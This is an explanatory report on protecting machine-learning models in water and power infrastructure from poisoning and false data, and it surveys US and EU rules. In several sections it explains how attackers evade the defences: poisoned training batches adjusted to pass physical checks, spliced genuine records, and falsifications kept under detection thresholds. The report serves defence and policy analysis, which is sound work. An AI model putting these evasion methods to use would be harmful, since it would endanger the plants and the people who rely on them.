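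### Physical checks on shared training

The paper proposes that decision for federated learning. Before the server accepts an operator's contribution, the training batch is checked against the physical rules, and the server excludes it if more than 1 per cent of the records break a rule.

In the simulation of ten sites, three of them hostile, the rules rejected none of the honest sites. When the server simply averaged the sites' contributions, adding recorded attacks to the training data as if they were normal lowered the shared detector's recall on those attacks by 11.7 percentage points.

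The researchers then tested an attacker who knows the rules and adjusts his false records to satisfy them. The server admitted 38 of 60 such batches, but the adjustment made the poisoned data less harmful. Together, the adjustment and the exclusions removed an average of 78 per cent of the damage across five ways of combining contributions (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 97). One adjusted batch contained a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour, which suggests that an ordinary limit on plausible values would have caught some of the false records that got through.

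An attacker can also splice together genuine records from different times, which pass inspection because each piece obeys the physics. Alternatively, he can submit honest data for inspection and train the model on something else. The paper's cryptographic proof lets an operator show that a batch obeys the rules without revealing the data, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on that batch.

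The physical check also misses attackers who train on honest data and then alter the resulting weight changes, so the server needs a separate rule for them. The experiment divided one plant's records among all ten sites, so it doesn't show how well the method works across ten different plants.

### Independent sensors and moving targets

With a second water-level gauge, the operator can compare two readings. With three gauges, the controller can use the middle reading. If the water is at 4 metres and an attacker makes one gauge read 3, the middle reading is still 4. The protection disappears if all three gauges share a server, or a password that the attacker has stolen.

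Staff can also check a model's output independently. CISA suggests training them to compare it with vibration, temperature or voltage readings and with their own senses. A technician can put a hand on a pump to feel whether it is running, and an attacker on the network cannot falsify that evidence.

Grid operators can also use the moving-target defence that Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor proposed. Devices on some power lines change the lines' electrical properties, which changes the table $H$ that an undetectable falsification depends on.

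In the example with two angles and three readings, the attacker added 0.1 to angle 1 and 0.1 to the reading of the difference. Suppose the operator has changed the line so that the third meter now shows 1.2 times the difference. The attacker would then need to add 0.12 to that reading to keep the false data consistent. If the attacker still adds 0.1, the residual rises from zero, but only to about 0.01.

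With the threshold of 0.05 from that example, the attack would still pass, and the control centre would notice a falsification only if it were about five times as large. Bigger changes to the lines or more accurate meters would make the test more sensitive. Changing the lines can increase power losses, because the operator moves them away from their cheapest settings. The defence also does little to stop an attacker who can learn the new settings before the next change.

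### Limits on what a model may command

A short fixed program between the model and the pump can limit the damage from a wrong output, whatever caused it. For the town's tank, the program might accept only set points between 2.5 and 3.5 metres and let the set point change by no more than 10 centimetres an hour. If an attacker deceived the model into outputting 4.8 metres when the set point was 3, the set point would rise only to 3.5 and would take five hours to get there, which gives the operator time to notice.

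Such limits can stop the model from carrying out the best plan. Before a heatwave, that may be to fill the tank to 4.2 metres, which a person would have to authorise. Limits on single commands also do not rule out a harmful sequence of commands. A model that starts and stops the pump every minute stays within the permitted levels but wears out the motor, so the program should also limit starts per hour.

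The limits fail if the gauge gives a false reading. If it reads 1 metre too low, a permitted set point of 3.5 metres lets the water rise to 4.5 metres, where only the float switch stops the pump.

Mechanical protection needs testing because a float switch can jam unnoticed. Suppose such a switch fails silently once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, a failure goes undetected for half a year on average, and the chance that the switch is broken when needed is about $0.5/50$, or 1 per cent. If they test it every five years, the chance is about 5 per cent.

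### Falling back to manual control

An operator who suspects a model should be able to switch it off and keep the plant running. CISA recommends deciding in advance how poor a model's outputs must be for the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control.

Regular practice keeps staff from losing the skills to run a plant manually. If a model's pumping schedule saves a waterworks 60,000 dollars a year in electricity, running without it one day a month gives up about 2,000 dollars of that, plus the staff's time. That seems a small price for keeping those skills at a waterworks, where the water level changes over hours.

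Operators are too slow to take over manually when events unfold in seconds, as they did in the Spanish blackout of 2025. A model that acts at that speed needs an automatic backup that follows fixed rules, and engineers have to keep the backup's settings up to date even if it rarely runs.

Attackers can target the fallback itself. If a few suspicious readings switch the model off, an attacker who only wants to raise costs or exhaust the staff can produce such readings repeatedly, making the model useless even though the plant stays safe.

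### The guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published the most detailed official advice on these choices. In its summary, the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine, advises operators to use AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, move data out of the plant to a separate AI system where appropriate, keep a person involved in critical decisions and install fail-safe mechanisms.

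Moving data outward means the plant sends its readings to the model, which has no standing connection back. An attacker who takes over the model's computer then can't use it to get into the plant's controls. But false readings can still reach the model along with true ones, and a person who trusts the model's bad advice can still act on it at the plant.

The agencies write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, and point out that a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. The document is unclear about whether this advice applies to other models. "Such as" suggests that it does, but the document also lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small predictive models inside controllers.

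The guidance advises caution with models that act directly on equipment, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It proposes using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. Buyers should ask vendors to list the AI components in a product, say where the models run and let the operator disable them. Operators should first test a model away from live equipment, and log its decisions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's.

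Parts of the guidance conflict. It names data poisoning as a threat but also recommends continually updating models with new plant data, and poisoning attacks on retrained detectors work through such updates. It also says that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection. That would replace a fixed limit with a learned one, which an attacker might be able to change through retraining. An operator who follows this advice would be safer keeping the fixed limit as a backup to the new detector.

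The worked example in the guidance shows how easily a planner can overlook deception. It assesses a fictional system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 per cent. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A deceived model could also report a failing generator as healthy, which is more dangerous.

The document is advisory, so operators can ignore it without penalty. It sets no minimum level of robustness for models. It acknowledges that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

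### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law to directly address attacks that deceive models. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

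These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European waterworks can install a pressure monitor that uses machine learning without meeting them.

The number of models the duties will cover depends on the meaning of "safety component". The recitals of the 2024 Act describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. They give a water-pressure monitor as an example.

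A demand forecast probably falls outside that description, though a false one can use up a grid's reserve. A model that runs the pumps is harder to classify, because the waterworks needs it to function but its failure could endanger people. The recitals also exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, which seems to leave out many of the attack detectors that researchers have deceived on testbeds.

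The maker of a system that does count normally checks its own compliance, without an outside examiner. The Act doesn't specify how large a change a model must withstand, or explicitly require a test against an adaptive attacker. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and the delay in writing them was one of the main reasons for the postponement. Systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline.

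Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, already covers larger energy, water and transport companies through national legislation. It requires them to manage the security of their networks and suppliers, and to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These requirements apply whether or not an attack involves a model. They make it harder for attackers to get the access they need, but do not address how the model behaves.

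### Binding rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act that covers models in infrastructure. Its rules differ by sector, and electricity has the strictest. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and a federal commission approves them and can enforce them with fines.

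NERC's security standards govern who can access important computers, how companies change the software on them and how they assess suppliers. The standards treat a machine-learning model on such a computer like any other software, so a company could follow the rules on software changes and still install a model that somebody had already poisoned.

One NERC standard, TOP-010, addresses a failure much like the one at FirstEnergy by requiring grid operators to have a monitor that alerts them when their alarm processor fails. This monitor would reveal a stalled alarm program, but not a deceived anomaly detector, which keeps running and reports normal conditions.

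The federal rules for water are much weaker. A 2018 law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including electronic and automated ones, and to review the assessment every five years. It doesn't require specific security controls. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

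Since 2021, the Transportation Security Administration has issued temporary directives requiring major pipelines and railways to take measures such as separating office networks from operational ones. Like the electricity standards, these directives protect the networks an attacker could use to reach a model, but not the model itself.

### What is voluntary and what no rule covers

| Rule or document | Force | What it does about a deceived model |
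|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | Requires protection against poisoning and evasion in safety components |
| NIS2 Directive | Binding through national law | Secures networks and suppliers; requires incident reports |
| NERC standards | Binding for the US bulk power system | Control access, software changes and suppliers |
| US water law of 2018 | Binding | Requires an assessment of risks, not particular controls |
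| US pipeline and rail directives | Binding but temporary | Protect and separate networks |
| Guidance of December 2025 | Voluntary | Advises on oversight, limits and fallback |
| European standards listed in that guidance | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them | Set out baseline security for AI models |

An operator can use a contract to make some of the voluntary advice binding on its suppliers. A waterworks could refuse to buy a leak detector unless the vendor discloses where the model came from, lets the buyer switch it off and pays for an independent adaptive test. A small utility has little bargaining power with a large vendor, though 40 utilities that buy together might have enough.

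None of these rules limits how much control a model may have over pumps or breakers, or specifies how a model that forecasts demand or sets a line's capacity must perform against an adaptive attacker. Local electricity networks in the United States mostly fall outside NERC's standards and under state regulators, whose requirements vary. In August 2026, the task force report by Zografopoulos and colleagues still listed standards and regulation among the areas that need more work.

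Incident reporting also has gaps. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which for infrastructure means disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. A blackout that ends within a day may not qualify unless it also kills or injures someone or seriously damages property. Operators also have to recognise an attack before they can report it.
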